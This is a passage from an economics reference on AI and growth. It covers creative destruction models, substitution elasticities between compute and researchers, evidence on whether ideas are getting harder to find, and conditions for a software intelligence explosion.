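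Business stealing has the opposite effect, encouraging too much research. Profit is a quarter of output in the example, so the inventor of a product that is only 5 per cent better can collect about 26 per cent of the old level of output each year. Most of that is profit taken from the previous incumbent. Market power adds to the excess because it holds wages at half of what a production worker adds to output. Firms therefore pay researchers less than the output society loses by moving them out of production.

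The balance depends on the size of each innovation and on what the displaced firm does next. In the following table, r remains 5 per cent and h remains 0.5. The best share is the one that maximises total output over time, discounted at 5 per cent a year.

| Improvement per innovation | Best share of people in research | Market share in research if the old firm leaves | Market share in research if the old firm cuts its price |
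|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| 6% | 33% | 47% | 3% |
| 7% | 57% | 47% | 5% |
| 8% | 75% | 47% | 7% |

If the old firm leaves, a tiny improvement earns nearly the same profit as a larger one, so the market does about the same amount of research whatever the improvement is worth. This is too much research when the improvement is below about 6.5 per cent and too little when it is above that. If the old firm stays and sells at cost, the new firm can charge extra only for the improvement, so business stealing almost disappears and the market does too little research in nearly every case.

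Aghion and Howitt (1990), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, found that business stealing tends to make an unregulated economy grow too fast. Firms also tend to choose innovations that are too small, which partly offsets this effect.

### When machines do the first stage of research

Aghion and colleagues use a two-stage version of the model to argue that AI could end growth. In the first stage, a new general technology arrives at a rate of μ a year, and AI raises μ. In the second, people do research to develop a product from that technology, and they succeed at a rate of hn, as before. Everyone then works in production until the next general technology arrives.

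The incumbent's position has one value while the economy waits for the machine stage, v₂, and another while people work on the human stage, v₁. With π₂ and π₁ as the profits in those two periods, the equations are

v₂ = (π₂ + μ·v₁) / (r + μ)

v₁ = π₁ / (r + hn)

A person who completes the human stage becomes the new incumbent at the start of a waiting period, so the wage during the human stage must equal h·q·v₂. Average growth is the size of a step divided by the average time for both stages:

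g = ln q / (1/μ + 1/(hn))

Aghion and colleagues say that as μ grows without limit, n obviously falls to zero. People would stop doing research because each innovation would lose its value too quickly. The human stage would then never finish, and growth would end.

This reference's own check of that step, below, doesn't support the conclusion. If μ is extremely large, the machine stage takes no time and v₂ becomes equal to v₁. The printed equations then reduce to those of the one-stage model, where half of all people do research.

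In this model, machines cannot complete an innovation alone. If nobody did research, no new product could appear and the incumbent would keep its profit forever. With the numbers used above, a single researcher could then expect to earn twelve times the production wage. People would go back into research, so zero research cannot be an equilibrium.

The zero-growth result does follow if the machine stage by itself is instead assumed to destroy the incumbent's profit, which amounts to setting v₁ to zero. The table compares the two cases, again with r = 5 per cent, q = 1.2 and h = 0.5. The research shares are for the human stage.

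| μ | Average wait for the machine stage | Share in research, equations as printed | Growth | Share in research if the machine stage ends the profit | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 94% | 1.5% | 94% | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 80% | 3.1% | 66% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 70% | 3.8% | 16% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1 year | 60% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 51% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| no limit | none | 50% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |

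In the printed model, faster machines discourage people from doing research during the human stage, as Aghion and colleagues expected. But these stages also recur more often, so the share of people in research, averaged over the whole cycle, rises from about one sixth to one half. Letting displaced firms compete on price would lower the limiting growth rate to about 2.6 per cent, still well above zero.

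If the machine stage ends the incumbent's profit, growth peaks at about 2.9 per cent when μ is near 0.3, and research stops when μ exceeds 0.55. That threshold would fall to about 0.25 if rivals also began to sell the old product at cost, because production wages would then be higher.

The two cases differ in whether a machine's discovery can hurt the incumbent by itself. Suppose machines propose new drugs and people run the clinical trials. In the model as printed, a promising molecule does not reduce the existing drug's sales while it is still in trials. The other case would apply if the machine's discovery also showed rivals how to copy the existing drug.

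Jones's corrected copy of the chapter marks several errors, but none at this step. The chapter's two qualifications concern other assumptions, one of which is that people must do the whole second stage. If machines could do it too, growth could again become explosive, as in the models that automate all research.

Aghion and colleagues also remark that faster machines cost nothing in the model. If raising μ cost money, AI developers would lose interest in paying for it as human research disappeared, because a general technology is useless until someone develops a product from it. AI would then stop improving before it ended growth. A footnote adds that this would not protect growth if very advanced AI became almost free to improve. In the printed equations human research never disappears, so the remark matters only if the machine stage destroys the incumbent's profit.

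### Near and distant ideas

Every innovation in these models is the same size. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) instead lets firms choose how ambitious to be. In its model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas, which may come from similar fields or very different ones. In one of the paper's examples of a distant combination, scientists used existing algorithms to sharpen the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred first images, and doctors later used the same algorithms to screen for disease.

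Combining distant ideas is less likely to succeed but produces a larger improvement. It also opens more opportunities for later researchers, some of whom will displace the firm that made the discovery. A firm goes further afield until

G = S + (u/e) · H/(r + H)

Here G is the percentage gain in quality from going slightly further, and S is the percentage fall in the chance of success. The last term is the cost of earlier displacement, where u is the percentage increase in opportunities for later researchers and e measures how strongly research firms get in one another's way. If e is low, new opportunities attract many new firms. H is the rate at which the whole economy innovates, like hn in the earlier model.

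AI does a share of the research tasks and people do the rest. AI makes all combinations easier to achieve, especially distant ones, so S falls, which encourages firms to be more ambitious. But AI also makes rivals more productive and, by cutting research costs, attracts more of them. H therefore rises, and a firm loses more by opening up opportunities for others. Firms become less ambitious if this second effect outweighs the first.

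A higher displacement rate does not by itself lead firms to prefer small innovations. The argument also requires radical discoveries to create more opportunities for the discoverer's future rivals than minor ones do. Otherwise, u would be zero, faster displacement would reduce the value of every innovation by the same proportion, and AI would only encourage more ambitious research.

In the baseline simulation, firms reach furthest when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, and growth keeps rising beyond that point. Solving the equations with the paper's parameters gives a chosen distance that roughly doubles as automation rises from almost nothing to 80 per cent, then falls by only about 1 per cent as automation approaches 100 per cent. Growth rises from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent a year over the whole range.

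Bazzichi and colleagues also simulate a case in which distant discoveries bring larger gains but help rivals more, and in which new firms can enter more easily. In that case, distance peaks when AI does only a quarter of research tasks. By the time automation is nearly complete, distance has fallen by about three quarters from that peak.

Growth slows if the fall in the average gain from an innovation outweighs the rise in how often innovations occur. In this second case, that happens once AI does more than about 70 per cent of research. Between that point and nearly full automation, innovations become about 74 per cent more frequent, but each adds about 46 per cent less on average, so growth falls by about 6 per cent. Growth is then still more than seven times as high as with almost no automation. Even this deliberately unfavourable example is therefore far from the end of growth in the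 earlier appendix.

Evidence on how AI affects the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent. But another study found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, shifted basic research towards proteins whose structure had been unknown. Neither study tests the displacement mechanism. Academic scientists don't usually hold a monopoly on what they publish, so a shortage of data in unfamiliar fields may explain the narrower range of topics better than fear of being displaced by rivals.

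Joshua Gans also models AI's effect on research direction and gets nearly the opposite pattern. In his models, weak AI encourages people to fill small gaps in existing knowledge, and only highly capable AI makes exploring further attractive. His result comes from how well AI can work between known points, while the result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* comes from competition. Both effects could operate at once, so a shift toward or away from radical research would not by itself show which model is right.

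Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms usually choose research that is less ambitious than would be best for society. With the number of research firms held fixed, society would gain from slightly more ambitious research whenever a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than 172 per cent, as almost any realistic discovery would. Firms consider the profit they lose when a discovery helps their rivals, but not what society gains from those rivals' work.

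### Imitation, secrecy and patents

A copier can take an innovator's profit without improving anything. Suppose that copiers do this at a rate of m a year. The value of an innovation falls to

v = π / (r + hn + m)

In the one-stage example, the share of people in research becomes (0.55 − m)/1.1. Growth falls from 4.6 to 3.7 per cent a year if m is 0.1 and to 2.5 per cent if m is 0.25. Research stops when m reaches 0.55, the same threshold as in the two-stage model when the machine stage destroys the incumbent's profit. Research keeps going in the printed model because the threat to the incumbent fades when people leave research, which doesn't happen in either of these cases.

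The outcome therefore depends on whether AI speeds up copying more than invention. When m is initially 0.1, 41 per cent of people do research. Research stops if AI then makes copiers ten times as fast without speeding up researchers, but the share in research rises to 45 per cent if AI makes both ten times as fast.

Aghion and colleagues expect AI to make reverse engineering easier, helping rivals work out how to make a product by examining it. They note that some threat of imitation can spur leading firms to innovate, but too much discourages them. Firms might also put more effort into entirely new kinds of product, where fewer rivals could copy them. Total growth would then depend on how much those new products add compared with improvements to existing ones.

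Easier reverse engineering would most directly weaken secrecy, because a secret protects a firm only until someone else works it out. But secrecy also hinders growth. In the Aghion-Howitt model, every innovator starts from the best existing product, so outsiders must be able to learn from it. If AI helped them learn, it could raise h as well as m. AI could therefore speed up growth in industries where rivals use it mainly to improve on products, and slow growth where they use it mainly to copy.

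Unlike secrecy, a patent publishes the invention and forbids others to copy it. Firms that could no longer rely on secrecy might patent more. However, inventors have often managed without patents. The Nobel Prize committee describes a database of 759 people who contributed to British technology during early industrialisation, 40 per cent of whom never took out a patent.

Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger and longer-lasting protection might encourage more radical innovation, but their model doesn't include patent length. Extending an ordinary patent would do little against the threat they describe, which comes from better products rather than copies. To prevent that, a patent would have to cover later improvements too. Growth depends on both the incumbent's profit and the next innovator's ability to enter, and a broader patent would make the profit safer but entry harder.

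The prospect of monopoly profit motivates innovators, but once they have it, they can use it to keep the next innovator out. Aghion regards this as the central contradiction of the theory. Established producers were blocking innovators long before modern patents. In 1561 the city council of Nuremberg, influenced by a metalworkers' guild, acted against the coppersmith Hans Spaichl, whose improved lathe threatened to put his competitors out of business.

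Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that patent protection and competition policy encourage innovation and productivity growth more effectively together than separately. Competition gives a firm a reason to try to move ahead of its rivals, and a patent lets it keep the reward if it succeeds. Aghion and colleagues leave open how AI would change this relationship.

The closest precedent Aghion and his co-authors offer for AI's overall effect is Salomé Baslandze's 2016 study of information technology. Computers and the internet helped firms innovate by making it easier to learn from one another, but they also made it easier for firms to take one another's business. Baslandze found that American productivity growth would have accelerated much more without the extra business stealing. Industries that draw heavily on knowledge from other fields gained the most, while more self-contained ones, such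 as textiles, lost ground. Aghion and his co-authors expect AI to have the same two effects and propose repeating her calculation to estimate the size of each.

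## Can machines and computing power replace people in production and research?

The explosive-growth and bottleneck views first disagree about the value of σ, a letter economists use for at least three different quantities. The task elasticity, which is the σ of the task model, is low if, for example, a hospital can't make up for a shortage of nurses with more scans. The capital–labour elasticity measures how far firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. The compute–researcher elasticity measures how well, inside AI companies, extra thought about experiments makes up for a shortage of chips to run them on. An estimate of one of these elasticities can be poor evidence about the others.

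### Complementary tasks, replaceable workers

Suppose that machines and people are equally good at any task both can do, and that the task elasticity is 0.5. With 100 units of capital and one of labour, output is 3.96 if machines can do only half of the tasks, as in the earlier example. If machines can do every task, firms will give them 99 per cent of the tasks, and output will be 101. Output in this second case always equals capital plus labour, K + L, so machines can replace workers one for one without limit. Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes, even though the tasks are still complements.

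Real machines are much better at some tasks than at others, so the economy lies between these cases. Suppose the task elasticity is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks, and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If the division of tasks stays the same, firms raise capital per worker by about 3 per cent. If firms also respond to the higher wage by automating 2 per cent of the tasks that people still do, capital per worker rises by about 7 per cent, and the measured capital–labour elasticity is 0.7.

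Estimates of the capital–labour elasticity therefore set only an upper limit on the task elasticity, for which Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If the task elasticity is low, machines can still replace people, but only by taking over more tasks, not by getting better at the tasks they already do.

### Estimates for capital and labour

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attribute the high figure to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that ignore how firms choose their capital. Correcting for these problems lowers the average to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti rely on this figure, and also cite Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who found values between 0.5 and 0.7.

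All such estimates face the difficulty that technology changes along with prices. In the American private sector, capital per worker grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1987 to 2021, while wages rose by 0.9 per cent a year relative to the cost of capital. If prices alone had caused the change, the elasticity would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But in a CES model

growth of K/L = σ · (growth of w/r) + (1 − σ) · (growth of labour's effectiveness − growth of capital's effectiveness)

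At σ = 0.5, labour's effectiveness must have grown 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Since TFP grew by only 0.58 per cent a year, a unit of labour must have become about 1.6 per cent more effective each year and a unit of capital about 0.9 per cent less effective. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, calculates that σ would have to exceed 1.38 for neither factor's effectiveness to have fallen.

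Automation can reduce the effectiveness of capital, even as computers improve, by spreading the same capital over more tasks. The same rise in capital per worker can therefore be explained by easy substitution or by steady automation with a low σ, and data on prices and quantities cannot separate the two without a further assumption. Young assumes that unexpected changes in the effectiveness of different inputs are unrelated. He calls this assumption "heroic" and tests how much his conclusions depend on it. Using data on 61 American industries, he estimates a capital–labour elasticity of around one half. Jones and Tonetti give his range as 0.4 to 0.5.

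Young's method counts a shift of tasks to machines as a change in effectiveness, not substitution, so his figure should be closer to the task elasticity than most estimates are. This makes 0.5 at least as defensible as 0.3. In Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for Φ, the feedback from extra output to further output, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ from about 1 to 1.3, which eventually makes growth explode.

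These studies also treat all capital as one type, although AI has more in common with software than with warehouses. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, separates the types for nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. He finds that information technology and intellectual property together have an elasticity of substitution with labour above 1, while traditional capital has one below 1.

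This seems to contradict the falling income share of computers, which Jones and Tonetti use as evidence for a low σ. Both findings could be right, because the computer series covers equipment, and Jerbashian finds that information technology and intellectual property are complements. As equipment gets cheaper, its own share can fall while the combined share of information technology and intellectual property rises. If AI behaves like this combination, the average elasticity for all capital will understate how easily AI replaces people.

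### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the chapter on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, has applied the task model to research budgets. In American data, labour takes about two thirds of research spending. Equipment, buildings and materials take the other third. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much faster a fixed budget could buy progress if machines became infinitely productive. Machine tasks would then cost nothing, so the whole budget could go to the tasks that people do. The rate of progress would rise by a factor of

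[1 / (p · (1 − s))]^(1/(1−σ))

where s is the machines' share of spending and p is the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. If AI takes over no new tasks, p is 1, and at σ = 0.5 the factor is 1.5², or 2.25. Even that is generous, since AI can't replace a particle accelerator or an electricity supply. If AI accounts for only half of the non-labour tasks, s is one sixth and the factor is 1.44.

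The result changes greatly once AI takes over work that researchers do now. The table shows the largest possible increase in the rate of progress when s is one third.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 48 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

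At σ = 0.5, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however productive it is at them. Past that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it needs to be. When machines already do half of all research tasks, they must become about 100 times as productive if they take over 60 per cent of the human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they take over 80 per cent. These are immediate effects, before discoveries become harder to find.

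Benjamin Jones takes the figure of 0.5 from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how a team's output depended on its members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The elasticity was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. This is good evidence that a strong researcher cannot easily make up for a weak colleague, but weaker evidence about machines, because nobody in the study had a thousand times more of one input than of another.

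The assumed elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs matters more than the spending data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts labour's share of research spending at around 70 per cent, but assumes an elasticity of 1. A thousandfold increase in cognitive work would then raise research effort 126-fold, before any loss from duplicated work. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same weights, it would raise effort only 3.3-fold. The results differ because the elasticity determines how fast the value of thinking falls as it becomes abundant, and spending shares only measure its value today.

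Benjamin Jones expects large gains from AI in fields where thinking is nearly the whole job, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains where experiments dominate, such as drug development. AI research has features of both. Its ideas are mathematics and code, but researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether one works.

### Chips and researchers inside AI companies

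AI companies use chips to test ideas, to run the AI systems that help with research, and to train their next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of chips for any of these purposes as a separate potential bottleneck, along with a shortage of people for the research tasks that AI can't do. (Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI.)

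*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the shortage of people in research. In the model, better technology makes AI cheaper to run and also shrinks the set of research tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so cheaper AI eventually adds little by itself. Automating more tasks helps more, because people can then concentrate on the rest. The model leaves out experiments by design, so its conditions for runaway progress apply only if there are enough chips for testing ideas.

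Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, take the opposite approach. They assume that AI can already replace human AI researchers completely and concentrate on the experiments. Leaving out a constant, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the computing power available for experiments, L is cognitive labour, and F is a CES function of the two. The number of AI researchers grows with A, since better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Whitfill and Wu hold the stock of chips fixed because they want to know whether software could improve explosively without new hardware.

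If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is above 1, an explosion occurs when φ + λ exceeds 1. If the elasticity equals 1, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of computing power. If it is below 1, research effort is limited no matter how many AI researchers are added, and an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, partly because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

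### Two opposite estimates

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies bought as prices changed. A company that minimises its costs will choose

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of computing power. The slope of this line is the elasticity. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although these periods add up to only 25. The slope is 2.58, so chips and researchers appear to be strong substitutes.

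However, a fixed amount of computing power may be worth less to researchers as AI models grow. A training method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so at some point researchers have to test it near full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of experiments that a company could run at the size of its largest models:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

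The factor x allows for smaller tests. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. In this version the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

The same purchases can imply a high or a low elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, depending on whether computing is measured in raw computing power or in full-size experiments. Suppose that wages stay the same while computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and that a company responds by buying 300 times as much of it per employee. Measured in computing power, the elasticity is about 2.5. Now suppose that training the company's largest model also takes 1,000 times as much computing power as before.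 A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much, and the company can run only 30 per cent as many per employee. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is about 0.26. In both cases the company spends 30 times as much on computing per employee, either because it is buying much more of something that has become cheaper or because it is paying more for experiments it can't do without.

Whitfill and Wu checked both versions in several ways. One check uses local wages for skilled workers to isolate pay changes that AI companies did not cause.

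| Check | Observations | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but in the last row the first estimate falls below 1, which changes chips and researchers from substitutes to complements (though its margin of error includes 1). The evidence for easy substitution therefore depends on how one calculates the price of computing power as well as how one defines an experiment.

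The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of full-size experiments never changes, whatever their price. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

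One statistical result favors the second version. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of a company's models to the calculation should not change the elasticity, but it falls from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the first version, though both versions could be wrong.

### Could AI researchers manage with fewer chips?

People who expect a software explosion reply that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. This helps only if experiments keep shrinking relative to the largest models. If they stay at a fixed fraction of the largest model's size, the conditions for an explosion are the same however small that fraction is. If the largest model grows tenfold and the stock of research chips stays the same, the fraction must fall tenfold just to keep the number of useful experiments constant. AI researchers might manage that by finding better rules for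 predicting a large model's behaviour from small ones, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out.

Better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that this gains nothing in the second version while a company keeps enlarging its best model, because research and training benefit equally and their ratio stays the same. But if the company stopped enlarging its models for a while, each doubling of efficiency would let its existing chips train twice as many test models of a given ability and run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs would double research effort at any value of σ, so the condition for an explosion would become φ + λ > 1 even if chips and researchers are strong complements. The result would then depend largely on whether lessons from models of today's ability still hold for more capable ones.

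AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at this skill. The AI researcher gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time to reach the best possible score. It decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. If a better researcher reached the same score with half the chip time, thought would have directly replaced computing power. But 40 chip-hours is tiny next to the computing power used to train a leading model, so success would not show that the same skill works on full-size experiments.

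Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates also rely on data from a period when computing power per employee rose, whereas an abundance of AI researchers would sharply lower that ratio. σ might not stay constant over such a large change. Companies might find it easy to replace chips with labour at first and then run out of ways to do so, in which case progress would speed up for a time and then stall. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on σ if it does stay constant, assuming equal weights on chips and labour and no loss from duplicated work.

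| Compute–researcher elasticity | Research effort if cognitive labour rises 1,000-fold | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 330 times | none |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Under Whitfill and Wu's condition, an elasticity of 0.9 rules out an explosion unless φ exceeds 1, but it still allows research effort to increase seventeenfold. In practice, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 matters far more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.

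### Measurements that could decide it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to computing. Companies already have the figures, and the share should rise as AI takes over work from people. But it would also rise if experiments became more expensive and companies had no substitute for them. The same ambiguity produced two opposite estimates from one set of purchases, so the spending share can't be used to determine σ.

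Benchmarks could help if researchers designed them around whole projects. Benjamin Jones recommends measuring AI and human performance on each step, then varying the inputs to see how the steps combine. He also warns against simple averages. If one system completes 50 per cent of the work on each of two essential steps, and another completes 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other, both average 50 per cent. But at σ = 0.5 the appropriate average is the harmonic mean, which gives the second system only 18 per cent.

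The most direct test is to assign chips and researchers at random and measure the resulting progress. Whitfill and Wu plan such trials. AI systems that do research make extreme ratios of researchers to chips practical to test, because a company can run 100 copies more easily than it can hire 100 people. With a fixed number of chips and equal weights, going from ten copies to 100 would raise research effort by only 9 per cent at σ = 0.5 but nearly eightfold at σ = 2.6, a difference that even a fairly crude experiment could detect.

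Such a test would have to vary the number of chips as well as the number of copies. If 100 copies achieve little more than ten, they may be short of chips, or they may all be trying the same ideas. Giving them ten times as many chips would raise effort about ninefold at σ = 0.5 if chips were the constraint, but much less if the copies were duplicating ideas. The experimenters would also have to repeat the test on increasingly large models. If the number of chips needed for a useful result grew in step with model size, the second of Whitfill and Wu's versions would be closer to the truth. If that number grew much more slowly, a software explosion would be harder to rule out.

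## Does automated research outrun diminishing returns?

If each discovery took much more work than the last, AI systems doing research would speed up progress only for a while, even with all the chips they could use. Economists have measured how fast the required work grows in industries where people do the research. The same calculation can be used to test whether the speedup would last in AI software, where AI may one day do all the research.

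### Research productivity since the 1930s

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If raising crop yields by 2 per cent a year once took ten plant breeders and now takes twenty, research productivity has halved. The figures below come from *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk that accepts the paper's measurements but disputes its conclusion.

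| Technology | Period | Increase in research effort | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times | steady at 35% a year |
| Yields of major American crops | 1969–2009 | 6 to 24 times, depending on the crop | steady at about 1.5% a year |
| Productivity of the whole economy | since the 1930s | 20 times | slower than before |

In medicine, where life expectancy was one of the measures, the number of researchers also grew enormously while progress continued at its old pace.

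The step from these results to φ uses the semi-endogenous formula for steady growth, g = λn/(1 − φ). Rearranged, it reads

(1 − φ)/λ = growth rate of researchers / growth rate of the technology

For chips, an 18-fold increase over 43 years is 6.7 per cent a year. Dividing by 35 gives 0.19, which Jones rounds to 0.2, so φ is about 0.8 if λ = 1. For the whole American economy he gets about 3, which puts φ near −2.

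Chips have the better φ, even though their research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, because they improved so much over the same period. Density doubled every two years, and each doubling took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. In the economy as a whole, keeping growth steady takes eight times as many researchers each time productivity doubles.

The data determine only the ratio of 1 − φ to λ. If extra researchers partly duplicated each other's work, so that λ were 0.5, the same results would imply a φ of −0.5 instead of −2.

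Transistor density may also be too narrow a measure. In a book from the OECD, Kressel points out that much chip research goes into other goals, such as energy efficiency, and argues that overall progress remains robust. If so, research productivity in chips fell by less than 7 per cent a year.

### Harder within a field

According to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026), Philippe Aghion told an audience there that "ideas are harder to find in each field, but not overall". In a 2025 model he built with co-authors, firms use up the possible improvements to each product line, but when an incumbent leaves the market, it makes room for a new line, where improvements are easy again.

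His evidence comes from economics. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) uses text analysis to sort 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of new articles rose to a peak and then declined. But newer topics kept replacing old ones, and the total number of articles kept rising.

The number of economists rose too, so a rising total doesn't show that returns held up. Papers in the sample grew by 3.2 per cent a year and publishing authors by 4.7 per cent. Over seventy years, that means nine times as many papers from about 25 times as many people. If every paper added equally to the stock of ideas, the formula above would give a ratio of about 1.5 and a φ of −0.5 (with λ = 1). Another explanation for the gap, from Aghion and colleagues, is that authors increasingly publish in journals outside the sample.

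A more basic problem with citing new fields to argue for a higher φ is that the economy-wide estimate already includes them. Entire industries have appeared since the 1930s, yet that estimate is −2, far below the 0.8 for chips alone. Either new fields have not opened fast enough to offset diminishing returns in old ones, or productivity statistics are a poor measure of how many ideas researchers find.

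### Ideas or markets

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue for the second possibility. They matched American patents to census records of every private-sector employer from 1977 to 2021. This let them separately study how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues treat as one.

Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. Earlier work had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues find one too if they look only at companies listed on the stock market. They also estimate how a firm's patents respond when it spends more. At the start of the period, a firm that doubled its research budget could expect about 20 per cent more patents, and by the end about 39 per cent more. (Their estimates aren't causal, but they do compare each firm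 with itself.)

The part of growth in sales per worker that was common to all firms fell, regardless of what they had patented. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken.

To check whether firms now patent trivial things, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to an essay in Asterisk, breakthroughs per dollar have roughly tripled since 1977. The essay also reports that the average patent's stock-market value has fallen and that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. On this account, researchers are as inventive as ever, but their employers find it harder to take business from incumbents.

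Both sets of results could be right, because Bloom and colleagues measure the percentage growth that each researcher produces, while Fort and colleagues count new ideas. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples. Each researcher then finds twice as many ideas a year, but adds them to a stock four times as large, so the growth per researcher halves. Rising patents per dollar fit any φ above 0. They are hard to reconcile with a φ of −2, because each researcher would then find only a sixteenth as many ideas after the stock quadrupled. This assumes that a patent adds a fixed amount to the stock. If each patent raised productivity by a fixed percentage instead, φ would have to be close to 1.

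Trammell and Korinek's threshold for explosive growth from automated research alone is λ/(1−φ) = 1. Again with λ = 1, this ratio is well below the threshold at φ = −2 but reaches 2 at φ = 0.5. If the obstacle to growth lies in markets, however, even a large increase in new ideas might not raise output much. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws on Fort and colleagues, one of whom works at the group, to argue that even millions of AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom. The patent evidence therefore makes rapid discovery by AI more plausible, but makes it less plausible that income would rise to match.

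*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, finds that research became more effective at raising a firm's own productivity but also made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. This suggests that faster obsolescence offset some of the growth from more effective research. If AI sped up every firm's research, part of the gain could be lost in the same way.

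### The threshold for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the test to AI software, meaning everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

The threshold is again r = 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If λ = 1, then r = 1/(1−φ), so the threshold is φ = 0. The equivalent figure is about one third for the economy as a whole and about 5 for computer chips.

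Suppose that 100 AI researchers take 30 days to double the efficiency of their own software. The same chips can then run 200 of them. If r is 0.9, the next doubling takes 2^(1/0.9), or 2.16, times as much work, so the 200 researchers need 32 days. If r is 1.1, it takes only 1.88 times as much work, and they finish in 28 days.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Days needed at r = 0.9 | Days needed at r = 1.1 |
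|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 200 | 32 | 28 |
| Third | 400 | 35 | 26 |
| Tenth | 51,200 | 60 | 17 |
| All ten together | | 435 | 230 |

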